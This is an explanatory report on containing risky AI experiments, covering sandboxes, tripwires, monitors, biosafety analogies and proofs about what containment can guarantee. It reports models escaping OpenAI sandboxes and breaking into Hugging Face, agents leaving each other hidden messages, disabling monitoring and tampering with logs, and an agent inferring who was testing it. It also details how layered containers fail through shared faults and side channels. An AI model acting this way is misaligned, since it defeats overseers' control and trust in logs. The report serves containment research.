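# Containing High-Risk AI Experiments: What Sandboxes, Transparency and Ethical Constraints Can Guarantee

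## What a "safe container" for AI experiments is

A safe container for AI experiments is an arrangement that lets researchers run an AI system whose behaviour they cannot yet predict, while keeping the effects within limits they set beforehand. The fullest version combines technical isolation, openness about what happens inside, and ethical limits on what anyone may try.

Before a laboratory decides what protections the public version of a new AI model needs, its staff want to know how well the model can break into computer systems. The direct way to find out is to let it try. OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, described such a test in July of that year. Its staff prompted several models to carry out advanced attacks in a closed-off computing environment, where they were allowed to use the network only to install software packages through an internal server.

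The tasks came from *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark, or fixed set of test problems, with 898 tasks built from real security flaws in ordinary programs, in the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Each task supplies a flawed program and an input that triggers the flaw. The model has to turn the flaw into a working attack and prove it by retrieving a secret string, the flag, which it can reach only by running code it has no permission to run. With two hours per task and the targets' standard defences switched off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. Switching the defences on cut the success rates substantially but not to zero. In the kernel tasks, the model starts inside a small restricted environment and has to break out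 of it, using the same skill that could let it escape the laboratory's own container.

### The basic terms

A model is a computer program, usually produced by automatic learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs. An agent is an AI that can also act. The glossary in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 participants, describes an agent as making plans, carrying out multi-step tasks and interacting with its surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. Most of the difficulty in containing AI comes from agents, because their commands take effect directly, whereas a program that only returns text needs a person to act on it.

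A training run is the process that produces or changes a model. In one common form, reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. An evaluation measures what a finished or half-finished model does without changing those numbers. Both can need containment, because an agent acts on real computers during training as well as during evaluation.

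The usual tool is a sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, which are software imitations of a machine running in a data centre. The model itself normally runs elsewhere. The sandbox executes the model's commands, such as editing a slide presentation, under restrictions on what code may run and whether the result can affect anything outside. For some tasks OpenAI switches off internet access, because the internet is the most direct way for a test to reach other people's machines. But programming work constantly requires software packages from public collections, so engineers are tempted to leave open a narrow, approved route to them, as OpenAI did.

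"Container" here means the whole arrangement of software, hardware, people and rules, of which the sandbox is only the technical part. The container's boundary is the set of points where anything can pass between the system under test and the rest of the world. These include the approved route for packages, the task descriptions going in, the answers coming out, and the logs that staff read afterwards.

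Developers train the models in their public products to refuse dangerous requests, and they add classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous activity. Staff also turn off some of these safeguards when they evaluate a model's attack skill, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done what was asked. The Singapore AI Safety Institute notes more generally that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, and that testing "helpful-only" versions, which lack the trained refusals, is one way to narrow the gap. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments with safeguards disabled for this reason. The laboratory therefore runs the model in its most dangerous form when it knows least about it, and the container has to prevent the harm that the missing safeguards would have prevented.

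### Three meanings of the word

So far "container" has meant technical isolation. In computer security, a sandbox limits an untrusted program's permissions and access to resources, and it is a good one if those limits hold. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) point out in *AI Sandboxes* that AI researchers now also use "sandbox" for simulators, virtual copies of physical equipment and supervised trials, and that a reviewer can tell little from the shared name about what a test has established.

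Lawyers and regulators use "sandbox" differently. A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a company tests a product under an authority's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. Financial regulators have run them, and the European Union's AI Act provides for them. The boundary is procedural, consisting of an approved plan, reports and a supervisor who can object, so a firm could take part without an isolated computer. Singh and colleagues note that such a scheme cannot by itself validate the technology.

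The remaining meaning, the one in which "safe container" is an everyday phrase, comes from psychotherapists and people who run group discussions. William Isaacs, director of the Dialogue Project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in The Systems Thinker's *Dialogue* that a container is the sum of a group's assumptions, shared intentions and beliefs. His example is a steel mill where managers and union members, after fifty years of hostility, came to question the labels "management" and "union". Corrigan's *Hosting and Holding Containers* adds that the boundaries of such a space are both physical and psychological. The purpose of a container is to let people take risks. In u-school's *Container Building*, a group first establishes trust and ground rules so that its members can take chances with one another.

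Therapists distinguish between holding and containing, a distinction that will matter for AI as well. *An Inverted Container in Containing and Not Containing Hospitalized Patients* recounts that the psychoanalyst Wilfred Bion modelled the container on a mother who picks up her baby's signals and names them. *The Art of Holding Perinatal Women in Distress* summarises Donald Winnicott's "holding environment" as a consistent setting with clear boundaries, reliable enough that a patient can fall apart in it. Holding supplies basic safety, some of which a locked room could provide. Containing, according to *The unbearable lightness of laughting*, requires the therapist to actively take in what the patient cannot yet bear and make it thinkable, which a locked room could not do.

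Facilitators disagree about the word "safe". SNF Paideia's *Of Safe Spaces and Sanctuaries* summarises the position of Brian Arao and Kristi Clemens, who reject "safe" as a description of difficult dialogue. They prefer "brave spaces" because they think the promise of safety is an illusion and participants need courage instead.

The idea of a safe container for AI borrows its technical barriers from computer security. It also borrows the regulators' idea that someone outside the experiment should know the plan and be able to object to it, and the facilitators' idea that people disclose mistakes and keep to limits when they trust one another. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, argued strongly for openness in July 2026, after the models in OpenAI's test escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. He said AI safety "won't be solved by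 any single company working in secret".

The combination has a weakness, though. Everyone whose conduct matters in a facilitated group has accepted the ground rules, whereas a model in a sandbox has not. Trust among the staff cannot close a hole in the software, but it can affect how they build and watch the boundary. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, observe that even a computer with no network connection may not stay disconnected, because developers open unplanned connections to get round technical problems. Such connections don't appear on the wiring diagram, so the boundary is more secure when team members admit to them than when they hide them.

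### From untrusted programs to boxed AI

Computer scientists were working on how to limit what an untrusted program can access long before AI made the problem urgent. In 1973 Butler Lampson coined the term "confinement problem" for the task of stopping a program from leaking the data it works on. Two principles from the same period still guide designers: least privilege, which gives a program only the access its job requires, and complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access. Singh and colleagues trace the development from these ideas to virtual machines and cyber ranges, which are closed networks where people practise attack and defence.

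"AI boxing" extended containment to an adversary that can reason about its own confinement. The Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing* defines it as isolating a powerful AI from the world except for limited communication with a human contact. It identifies two difficulties, which are keeping the AI from acting on the world and keeping it from persuading its keeper to let it out. The science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that such confinement was hopeless in principle. He compared the AI to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and argued that the prisoner would sooner or later find helpful-sounding advice that led to their release.

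In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used a game to test whether an AI could persuade a person to release it. One person played the AI and another the gatekeeper, over text chat, and the AI player won if the gatekeeper agreed to open the box. Yudkowsky played five times, with volunteers who had to listen for at least two hours. Justin Corwin played 26 times, with people Corwin had approached and no time limit. Both won many of their games, but not all. It is hard to know how much weight to give these results, because Yudkowsky never published the transcripts, the gatekeepers were hardly a random sample, and nothing real depended on the outcome. The games do show that at least some people would be wrong to predict that they would simply say no.

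Two 2012 papers, one by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom and the other by Roman Yampolskiy, examined ways to contain a high-risk AI. Much of this writing assumed the container would permanently hold an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. A forum post, *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely*, proposed using the container for experiments instead. It argued that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with general human-like ability, might arrive before anyone could build safety into it. Below some level of intelligence, the post argued, containment would make an AGI safe enough to experiment on, which might be the only way to understand it.

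Babcock and colleagues turned that idea into an engineering programme in 2016. They considered earlier proposals, such as letting the AI answer only a few multiple-choice questions, too burdensome for any project with competitors, and asked what less burdensome measures could achieve. They treated containment as a special case of running untrusted code, closely related to malware research. Their example is an AI with no malicious intent, trained to get high scores at Super Mario Brothers. It explores the game thoroughly, finds bugs that let it run its own code, and writes the largest possible number into the score field. If the software around the game can represent a still larger number, pursuing a higher score leads the AI out of the game and onto the host computer.

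Today's evaluation sandboxes descend from both lines, but they are rather different from the box of the 2000s. They hold agents that have tools and hours to work, and no human gatekeeper approves each output. Persuasion is therefore less of a concern for now than software flaws, which the models in OpenAI's test used to get out. The reasons for sandboxing are also more ordinary. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists sandboxing agents among its research priorities for the economy, so that their mistakes stay contained.

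### Two jobs

Babcock and colleagues wanted the container to let researchers safely test a system they do not fully understand and to give them results they can trust. The need for trustworthy results explains much of how ExploitGym works. An agent that captures the flag succeeds only if a second AI system reads the record of everything the agent did and confirms that it used the flaw it was given. Without that check, a high score could mean very little, because the agent might have found an easier flaw or copied a published attack.

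One event can defeat both purposes. If an agent leaves the sandbox and finds the answers on someone else's computer, it has done harm outside and spoiled the measurement inside. The two purposes can also conflict. Cutting every connection limits harm, but the model then works in conditions unlike those it would meet in use. Reducing safeguards gives a truer picture of the model's abilities but increases the harm it could do if the boundary fails. Babcock and colleagues noticed early that a test to show whether a system is safe to test may itself be unsafe to run. Researchers therefore have to choose the strength of the container before they know how strong it needs to be.

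### The argument for the safe container

Nobody who favours experimenting under these conditions has to believe that containers never leak. The more defensible position is that leaks will be survivable, because people will notice them and act, and because the experiments with the worst possible leaks will not take place. Transparency, in this argument, means that a named party has access to named information about an experiment early enough to act on it. Collapse means a failure from which the experimenters, or society, cannot recover and try again. Written out, the argument runs:

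1. The boundary holds, or its failures are small.
2. Transparency reveals failures early, while they are still small.
3. Someone who is able and willing to stop the experiment sees them.
4. Ethical limits rule out the worst experiments, those in which even a brief failure would be too much.
5. Trust keeps disclosure and restraint going, from one experiment to the next and under competition.

Therefore experimentation does not lead to collapse.

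## What a container has to do

The argument for the safe container assumes that the boundary holds or that its failures are small. Whether it holds depends on what it has to stop, which includes more than internet traffic. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues listed six requirements for a container and wrote that no software available at the time met all of them. They also warned against relying on an air gap, a physical separation between a computer and all outside networks. An air gap leaves fewer routes in and out, but it doesn't protect the test data or hardware from tampering.

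### The six requirements

A container should prevent unintended channels in both directions, so that developers know exactly what their system interacts with. Besides the network, Babcock and colleagues list the radio signals a computer gives off, deleted files that remain on a disk, and anything a system can store in one test and read in the next. Inward channels matter because a system can learn from them where it is and who is running it. In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and asking it to find out all it could about its situation. Staff had blocked outside network access, apart from internal relays to language models. The agent identified the institute and inferred an employee's full name from details left in the sandbox.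 It also used a list of more than a thousand model names to reconstruct a timeline of the institute's research. Staff hardened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information in other ways.

Staff can also wrongly believe they have cut the connection. In tests by Irregular, a firm that evaluates models for OpenAI, the models were told they had no internet access, but OpenAI reported that a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

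The container must also keep the system away from its own logs and debugging information, so that a programmer who pauses and inspects it sees the computation that actually took place. An air gap doesn't prevent tampering, since an agent can edit a log just as easily on a disconnected machine. In most agent sandboxes, a supervisor program enforces the rules and writes the log. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, point out that such a log is only as reliable as the isolation between supervisor and agent, and that audits after recent incidents found agents that had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. Their design runs the supervisor in a separate virtual machine that the processor isolates from the agent, and anchors the log in an outside ledger that accepts only additions. Even a protected log can be incomplete, because an action that never reaches the recording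 program leaves no record. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a related design, therefore gives the agent's machine no exit except through checkpoints that record what passes.

The reliable checks that Babcock and colleagues describe are tripwires, tests that run during the experiment and halt it when something looks wrong. A tripwire might fire when the system leaves part of its container or explores a part of the computer that its task does not involve. The system should not be able to remove the tripwires or study them in detail. Without tripwires, an air gap might keep a misbehaving system in the building, but nobody would know it was misbehaving.

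A container has to stop a breach as well as detect it. When a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet in September 2026, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Human response also takes time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of 30 minutes for issuing an alert after monitors detect something, then gives staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for an hour even if everyone followed the rules. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, adds that designers of tripwires may not know what to look for, especially if the AI is trying to avoid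 detection.

Reproducibility lets experimenters rerun the system on the same inputs, with measuring instruments added, and get the same result. Without it, they cannot study strange behaviour that occurred only once. All randomness should come from a recorded starting number, called a seed, and none from chance differences in timing between processes. Singh and colleagues found that outside services change over time and spoil later reruns, so cutting the network connection helps a little. But timing and software versions also vary on disconnected computers.

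After a test, staff should be able to restore the hardware to its original state. The worst threat to this secure reset is a change to the firmware, the built-in software that starts a machine and controls its parts, because it survives erasing the disk. Babcock and colleagues would never give the system device access that would let it rewrite firmware. An air gap cannot undo such a change, which matters because a machine isolated for one experiment may be online for the next.

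Finally, experiments that run at the same time or on the same hardware should be unable to pass information through side channels, meaning routes the designers did not intend for communication. Two agents behind the same air gap can still do this. In OpenAI's July incident, agents left one another messages in a shared package service, as OpenAI reported in August. The company later had its own models attack improved containers, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported in October that the findings again included communication across isolated tasks. Such communication makes the experiment's measurements unreliable, because one agent may submit another's answer. It also lets each agent continue an escape attempt from where the last one stopped.

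### The layers and their gaps

Engineers build containers from a few standard kinds of isolation. *SideKernel* (2026) sorts the software kinds by what forms the boundary: a programming language's runtime, a kernel that all the programs share, or a separate kernel for each program. Physical separation falls outside this classification.

The innermost layer is a safe programming language, such as Rust or Haskell. These languages prevent common errors that attackers rely on heavily, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. They do not prevent such errors in the libraries a program calls, many of which are written in less safe languages. Some computations can also disturb the hardware directly, whatever the language. Present-day agents write and run their own code, so this layer mostly protects the software around them, such as the supervisor and the logging program.

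An operating-system sandbox lets a program use only the files and other resources on a list. Engineers often package programs this way in what they call containers, a narrower use of the word than in this report. The weak point is the kernel that these containers share. *Tracekit Box* notes that a kernel bug in one of them is a bug in all of them. One remedy is to put an imitation kernel between the agent and the real one to filter the agent's requests before they reach the real kernel.

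A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel still has to get through the software that imitates the hardware. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reports in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that testers who set one of OpenAI's models against an ordinary virtual machine concluded that it is "not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent". The software that imitates the hardware is large, and stripped-down versions expose less to attack, but OpenAI found that its attacking models could escape even from hardened virtual machines.

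Graphics processors, which do most of the computing in AI, make containment harder. Babcock and colleagues worried that these chips have very complex firmware and share memory with the host computer without the protections that ordinary processors have. Ten years later, *Steerability via constraints* (2026) used a virtual machine for full isolation but went back to software containers when the agent needed a graphics processor, because connecting one to the virtual machine was too cumbersome. It did so despite the known risk that programs can escape from software containers.

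An air gap isolates the whole installation but changes nothing inside it. It also fails if staff make unplanned connections or radio emissions carry information out. Shielding against those emissions exists, but the military is its main user.

The layers of isolation an experiment needs depend on what the model can do. AISI divides isolation into three kinds: limits on the tools a model may use, protection of the host machine, and limits on the model's access to other systems over the network. A model that cannot run code poses little risk to the host, while one that runs code for hours needs strong host and network isolation, and restricting its tools would defeat the purpose of the test.

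### Light, medium and heavy containment

Babcock and colleagues classify containment measures by how much they burden researchers. A light measure is about as much of a burden as adopting a software library. Their simplest example is an off switch within easy reach. A medium measure noticeably slows the system or makes it harder to develop. A heavy measure severely hinders performance, development or usefulness. The old proposal to allow only a few multiple-choice answers would have been a heavy measure. In 2016 they thought that light measures were enough for the research of the day and that researchers were unlikely to accept more. They doubted that light measures would be enough for systems that had demonstrated an ability to improve themselves.

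Recent designs give some idea of the overhead. For an imitation kernel it is light. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI in healthcare, reports that the kernel adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Airlock's overhead is probably medium. In the prototype that Abdollahi and colleagues built, file access and short messages slowed by less than 15 per cent. Network capacity fell by half or more, which they expect to matter little for typical agent tasks. Monitoring also has a medium overhead. OpenAI estimates that it uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored.

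Switching to stricter containment also disrupts research. After the July incident, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". A laboratory that starts with light containment and discovers that it needs more may have to pause when doing so is most disruptive.

The labels refer to cost, so a heavy measure is not necessarily a strong one. An air gap can be expensive for developers and still leave the logs unprotected. Researchers may, however, be able to prove something about some heavy measures. Containment can also be too heavy to be useful. Conitzer observes that a sandbox that allowed no interaction with the world would be useful only for seeing whether the AI could break out. Any useful container has an interface, which limits its strength because an AI confined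 to text messages might still persuade someone to open the container.

### The comparison with biosafety levels

Biologists match the precautions in a laboratory to the danger of the material. Level 1 laboratories need few controls because they handle fairly harmless material, and level 4 laboratories need highly advanced ones. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that these levels inspired the AI Safety Levels at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and that each AI Safety Level specifies the precautions required before the company trains a system of that kind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) gives the definitions as they stood then. Level 1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, and level 2 those with early signs of dangerous abilities. Level 3 covered systems that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a low degree of autonomy.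 Anthropic had not yet defined level 4 in the same detail.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to data. It proposes five levels for pathogen data, based on how much each type is expected to add to the dangerous abilities of a model trained on it.

Containing AI experiments resembles containing biological ones in several ways. Strong containment is expensive in both fields, so it makes sense to reserve it for work that needs it. Biological laboratories also have tripwires. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for automated laboratories, describes airborne particle counters and regular microbial sampling, with software that suspends operations when contamination passes a limit. Both organisms and programs can copy themselves, so a small leak can grow.

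Unlike a pathogen, an AI model can search for a way out of its container, so a sandbox that is adequate for one model can be useless for the next. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user when they reached a limit of the sandbox, but that a new model often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside it.

The tiers also assume that someone knows the hazard in advance. A biologist usually knows which organism is in the vial, but an AI laboratory often runs an experiment to find out what its system can do. OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that Astra, a model then in development, might have critical skill at cyberattacks, and only then extended its monitoring to everything the model did with tools. A laboratory that assigns containment by level therefore has to base the level on what the system might be able to do. Babcock and colleagues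 similarly wrote that a container should stay secure even if the system is significantly more intelligent than its developers expected.

### Why several layers may be worth little more than one

Since every layer has gaps, Babcock and colleagues recommend defence in depth, in which a system can attack an outer layer only after breaking the one inside it. The detectors sit in the outer layers, where the system has more trouble finding and evading them. The layers are meant to give developers time to notice the first break and shut the system down before it gets through the second.

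The protection that extra layers add depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose a container has three layers, and each fails in one trial out of 100 because of its own faults. If those faults are independent, all three layers fail together in 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 of trials, or one in a million. If a shared fault also opens all three at once in one trial out of 1,000, they all fail in 1/1,000 + (999/1,000 × 1/1,000,000) of trials, which is about 0.001001, or almost exactly one in 1,000.

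The shared fault makes the container fail a thousand times as often as calculated by simple multiplication, and it causes 99.9 per cent of the failures. Over 10,000 trials, the container would open about ten times with the shared fault, but would have only about a 1 per cent chance of opening at all without it. Adding a fourth layer of the same quality would make almost no difference if the shared fault opened that layer too, whereas halving the frequency of the shared fault would halve the total number of failures. These figures are invented, and the failure rates would not stay constant with a capable agent inside, because the agent could use what it learned from earlier attempts in later ones.

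Shared faults are easy to build in by accident. Several sandboxes may run on one kernel, or several agents may hold the same password to one service, as they did in OpenAI's July incident. Singh and colleagues' general rule is that controls relying on the same sensor, clock or source of authority can fail together if that shared part fails. The people who read the output are also a shared part. Babcock and colleagues consider the system's outputs especially critical to defend, because an attack through them can bypass several layers at once. Their follow-up paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), includes social engineering, the manipulation of staff, among the threats a container should withstand.

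In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule that no single compromise of a task or supporting service should give access to the internet or other internal networks. Within weeks, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that agents had got out again despite the upgrades.

A design that removes one shared fault can create another. Airlock separates the supervisor from the agent, but it puts rule enforcement, passwords and logging together in the supervisor's virtual machine. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that if an agent took over that machine, all three protections would fail from then on, and only the log entries already anchored outside it would remain trustworthy. Airlock also leaves some side channels open, such as timing and competition for shared hardware.

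Layers of different kinds are less likely to share a fault. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) starts with sandboxes during research, followed by alignment tests and close monitoring when staff start to use a model inside the company. Conitzer proposes making one layer weak on purpose. The AI sits inside two nested sandboxes, with an off switch between them, and its main goal is to be switched off. The inner sandbox is just strong enough that an AI able to break out of it would be worrying. An AI that becomes too capable therefore reaches the switch and uses it before it can get through the outer sandbox. Conitzer does not claim that this would necessarily work. The AI must really have the goal its designers gave it, and the designers must have thought of every dangerous ability.

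### What a contained test can show

A container must also produce trustworthy results. Singh and colleagues distinguish five overlapping types of AI sandbox: simulations, digital twins (virtual copies linked to real equipment), security ranges, regulatory schemes, and environments in which agents use software tools. They then ask what people can conclude from a result in each kind of setting, and four settings cover most cases.

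| Setting | What it can support | What it cannot support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: the system acts in a computed model of the world | How it behaves across many repeatable variations of the modelled situations | That it would behave the same way in the real world |
| Testbed: a fixed set-up of equipment and software | How it performs with that hardware, software and workload | That the result extends to other equipment or conditions |
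| Cyber range: a closed network for attack and defence | How particular attacks and defences turn out, with the damage contained | Physical safety, or safety in ordinary use |
| Supervised field trial: real conditions with restricted authority | Which incidents occur and when people have to intervene | The cause of a software fault that nobody logged |

Each setting in the table is closer to real use than the one above it and exposes more people to harm. The earlier settings are still useful after a field trial, because staff cannot rerun a test on a real street or in a real factory with only one detail changed.

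To prevent people from reading too much into a result, Singh and colleagues grade the evidence for a claim on up to fifteen dimensions, such as containment, realistic timing and reproducibility. Each grade is absent, weak, moderate or strong. The claim as a whole can then rank no higher than its weakest necessary dimension:

*grade of the claim = the lowest grade among the dimensions it needs*

A safety claim needs all of its supports, so a strong result on one dimension cannot make up for a missing result on another. Containment layers are different because an escape requires all of them to fail, which means one good layer can make up for a poor one. The rule gives an upper limit rather than a probability, and even strong grades on every dimension would not prove that the system is safe.

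One worked case concerns a program that detects attacks on a water plant. On a testbed with real controllers, the records, the containment and the realism of the network can all receive a strong grade. The claim that the detector would protect another plant is still weak, because nobody has shown that the attacks on the testbed resemble the ones that plant would face. The narrower claim that the detector behaved in a certain way on this equipment against these attacks can be strong.

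Someone might infer from an agent's high scores with simulated tools that it would be safe with real accounts. The records may be complete and the test repeatable, but if nobody has tested whether the permission controls would hold with real accounts behind them, neither containment nor the claim as a whole can be graded. The test shows only that the agent completed its tasks with the tools and permissions it had.

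The same reasoning applies to tests of attack skill such as ExploitGym. A model's score can be strong evidence of how well it attacks the targets it was given without showing that the laboratory's container would hold it. Singh and colleagues give a strong grade on containment only if someone has tested the boundary itself and the means of stopping the experiment.

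## What can be proved about containment

Testing a boundary shows that it held against the attacks tried. A proof could also cover attacks nobody has thought of, which matters when the system inside may be better at finding attacks than the people who built the container. A containment guarantee is a statement that, under given assumptions, a named kind of event will not cross the boundary. Researchers have proved several useful guarantees. They have also proved that no program can examine every other program and correctly identify the harmful ones, which rules out the most convenient guarantee.

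### Why no program can detect every harm in advance

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) starts with a hypothetical perfect checker. For any program and input, the checker always finishes and correctly determines whether running the program on that input would harm humans. With such a checker, containing a superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best human minds, would be simple. A control program would run the checker first and start the AI only if the checker found that doing so would not harm humans.

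Their proof that the checker cannot exist depends on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program answers this correctly in every case. Suppose such a predictor existed. Someone could then write a contrary program that takes another program's text and uses the predictor to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If the prediction is "stops", the contrary program loops forever, and if the prediction is "loops", it stops. Whichever prediction the predictor makes about the contrary program running on its own text is therefore wrong.

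The step from halting to harm is short:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I with no connection to the outside world and then carries out a fixed harmful action.
3. Running T in isolation hurts nobody. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T stops on I, and does none if T runs forever, because it never gets to the harmful line.
4. Give HaltHarm to the perfect checker. "Harmful" means that T stops on I, and "harmless" means that it never does.
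5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Nothing can do that, so there is no perfect checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that the machine could simulate any program and that at least one of its operations harms people. They conclude that no single algorithm handles every case, and that the best available checker will have a nonzero error rate, though it may be very small.

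The result reached the public in a broader form, as in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The next month the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, objected to such readings. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) traces the core of the argument to Henry Gordon Rice, who showed in 1953 that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program has a given property of this kind. But engineers can often predict what the particular programs they work with will do. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes is easy to certify. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

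Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They accept that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. They doubt that it could help with a superintelligence, because people would want one to work on problems like epidemics or climate change, with the state of the world as its input. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. This answer seems weak for present-day agents, which routinely write and run new code, and a test such as ExploitGym would be pointless if they couldn't. The point about particular programs is much stronger, because engineers can prove things about the container instead of the AI.

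The theorem also uses a stricter definition of containment than a laboratory needs. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if the control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise, but a laboratory does not have to run every harmless program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that a gatekeeper can still work from a list it can check, provided the list contains every program it must admit and none it must refuse. The software that screens small extension programs for the Linux kernel works roughly like this. It admits only the extensions it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

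### Why testing for longer doesn't settle it

Watching a program can prove that it breaks a rule of the form "never do this", but not that it never will, because a program that has behaved well for a thousand steps might break the rule on the next one. Pérez-Acle gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A short program checks the even numbers in turn and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one that breaks the conjecture, so it is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. In a simulation that examined every even number up to 2,000,004, the program passed every test with a time limit. A similar program, built on the false claim that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

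How often this matters depends on where the programs come from. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. An eight-step test missed up to 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, while tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Unsafe behaviour in random programs seldom takes long to appear, but someone writing a program to defeat the test can delay it for as long as they like. A capable agent inside a container is more like that author than like a random generator.

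A checker can always determine whether a program will break a rule within a set time, but not always quickly. Suppose a checker is designed to predict whether a program will break a rule within an hour, and to do so faster than by running the program. Someone can write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then breaks the rule if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if it is "unsafe". If the checker finishes well within the hour, its verdict on that program is wrong. In the worst case, then, analyzing the code is no faster than running it in a sandbox for the full hour.

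Real computers have finite memory, so a perfect checker could in principle go through every state the machine can be in, but the number of states makes this impractical. A memory of m bits has 2^m possible states, and 300 bits already allow more states than the observable universe has atoms. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that a certificate for one fixed system doesn't carry over once the system modifies itself, and that no algorithm can decide in general whether the next modification will preserve its safety. A lasting certificate is therefore possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

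This applies directly to training runs, where the model changes continually, so a certificate issued on Monday would give little assurance about the model on Friday. Gumbau Mezquita counts boxing among the measures that must give up generality, speed or exactness to get around the problem. That trade-off can suit an experimenter, because a proof about the boundary stays valid while the model changes, as long as the boundary doesn't change with it.

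### Blocking an action without predicting it

Containing a program does not require predicting what it will do if the container can stop it when it attempts a forbidden action. Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules this approach can enforce. He considered monitors, which follow a program step by step and end the run when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. A monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done with different input.

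It follows that a monitor can enforce a rule only under three conditions:

- Each run must either obey or break the rule by itself, whatever happens in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing it does afterwards can put that right.
- Any run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. They have the form "this event never happens", and they don't necessarily make a system safe in the everyday sense.

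Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. The first allows everything. When the program first reads a file, the monitor switches to the second state, which allows everything except sending messages. The monitor doesn't have to analyze the file's contents or the purpose of a message.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) connects this to the halting problem. Its example is a rule against writing to the part of a disk from which a computer starts up. Deciding in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever do so is as hard as solving the halting problem. A monitor can still enforce the rule by stopping the program when it is about to write there. The same method works for HaltHarm, since the monitor can let T run for any length of time and stop the program if it reaches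 the harmful line.

In the proof, harm is a single line of HaltHarm, an operation that a monitor could detect. In a laboratory, someone has to define harm as specific events, such as a connection to an outside address or a change to a protected file. The monitor will enforce exactly that definition, so it will miss any harm the definition leaves out. Schneider recognised that the rule about messages works only if the designers have found every way of sending one, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". The monitor must also be able to stop the program, and the program must be unable to tamper with the monitor. If those conditions hold, several monitors can run together and enforce all their rules at once.

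Some rules fail the conditions for enforceability. No monitor can enforce "every request eventually gets an answer", because an unanswered request might still be answered later. If the rule sets a deadline in seconds, a monitor can easily detect a violation but cannot prevent it, because it cannot stop time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) therefore separates the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. This distinction is useful for AI containers, where staff can easily mistake a mechanism that detects violations for one that prevents them.

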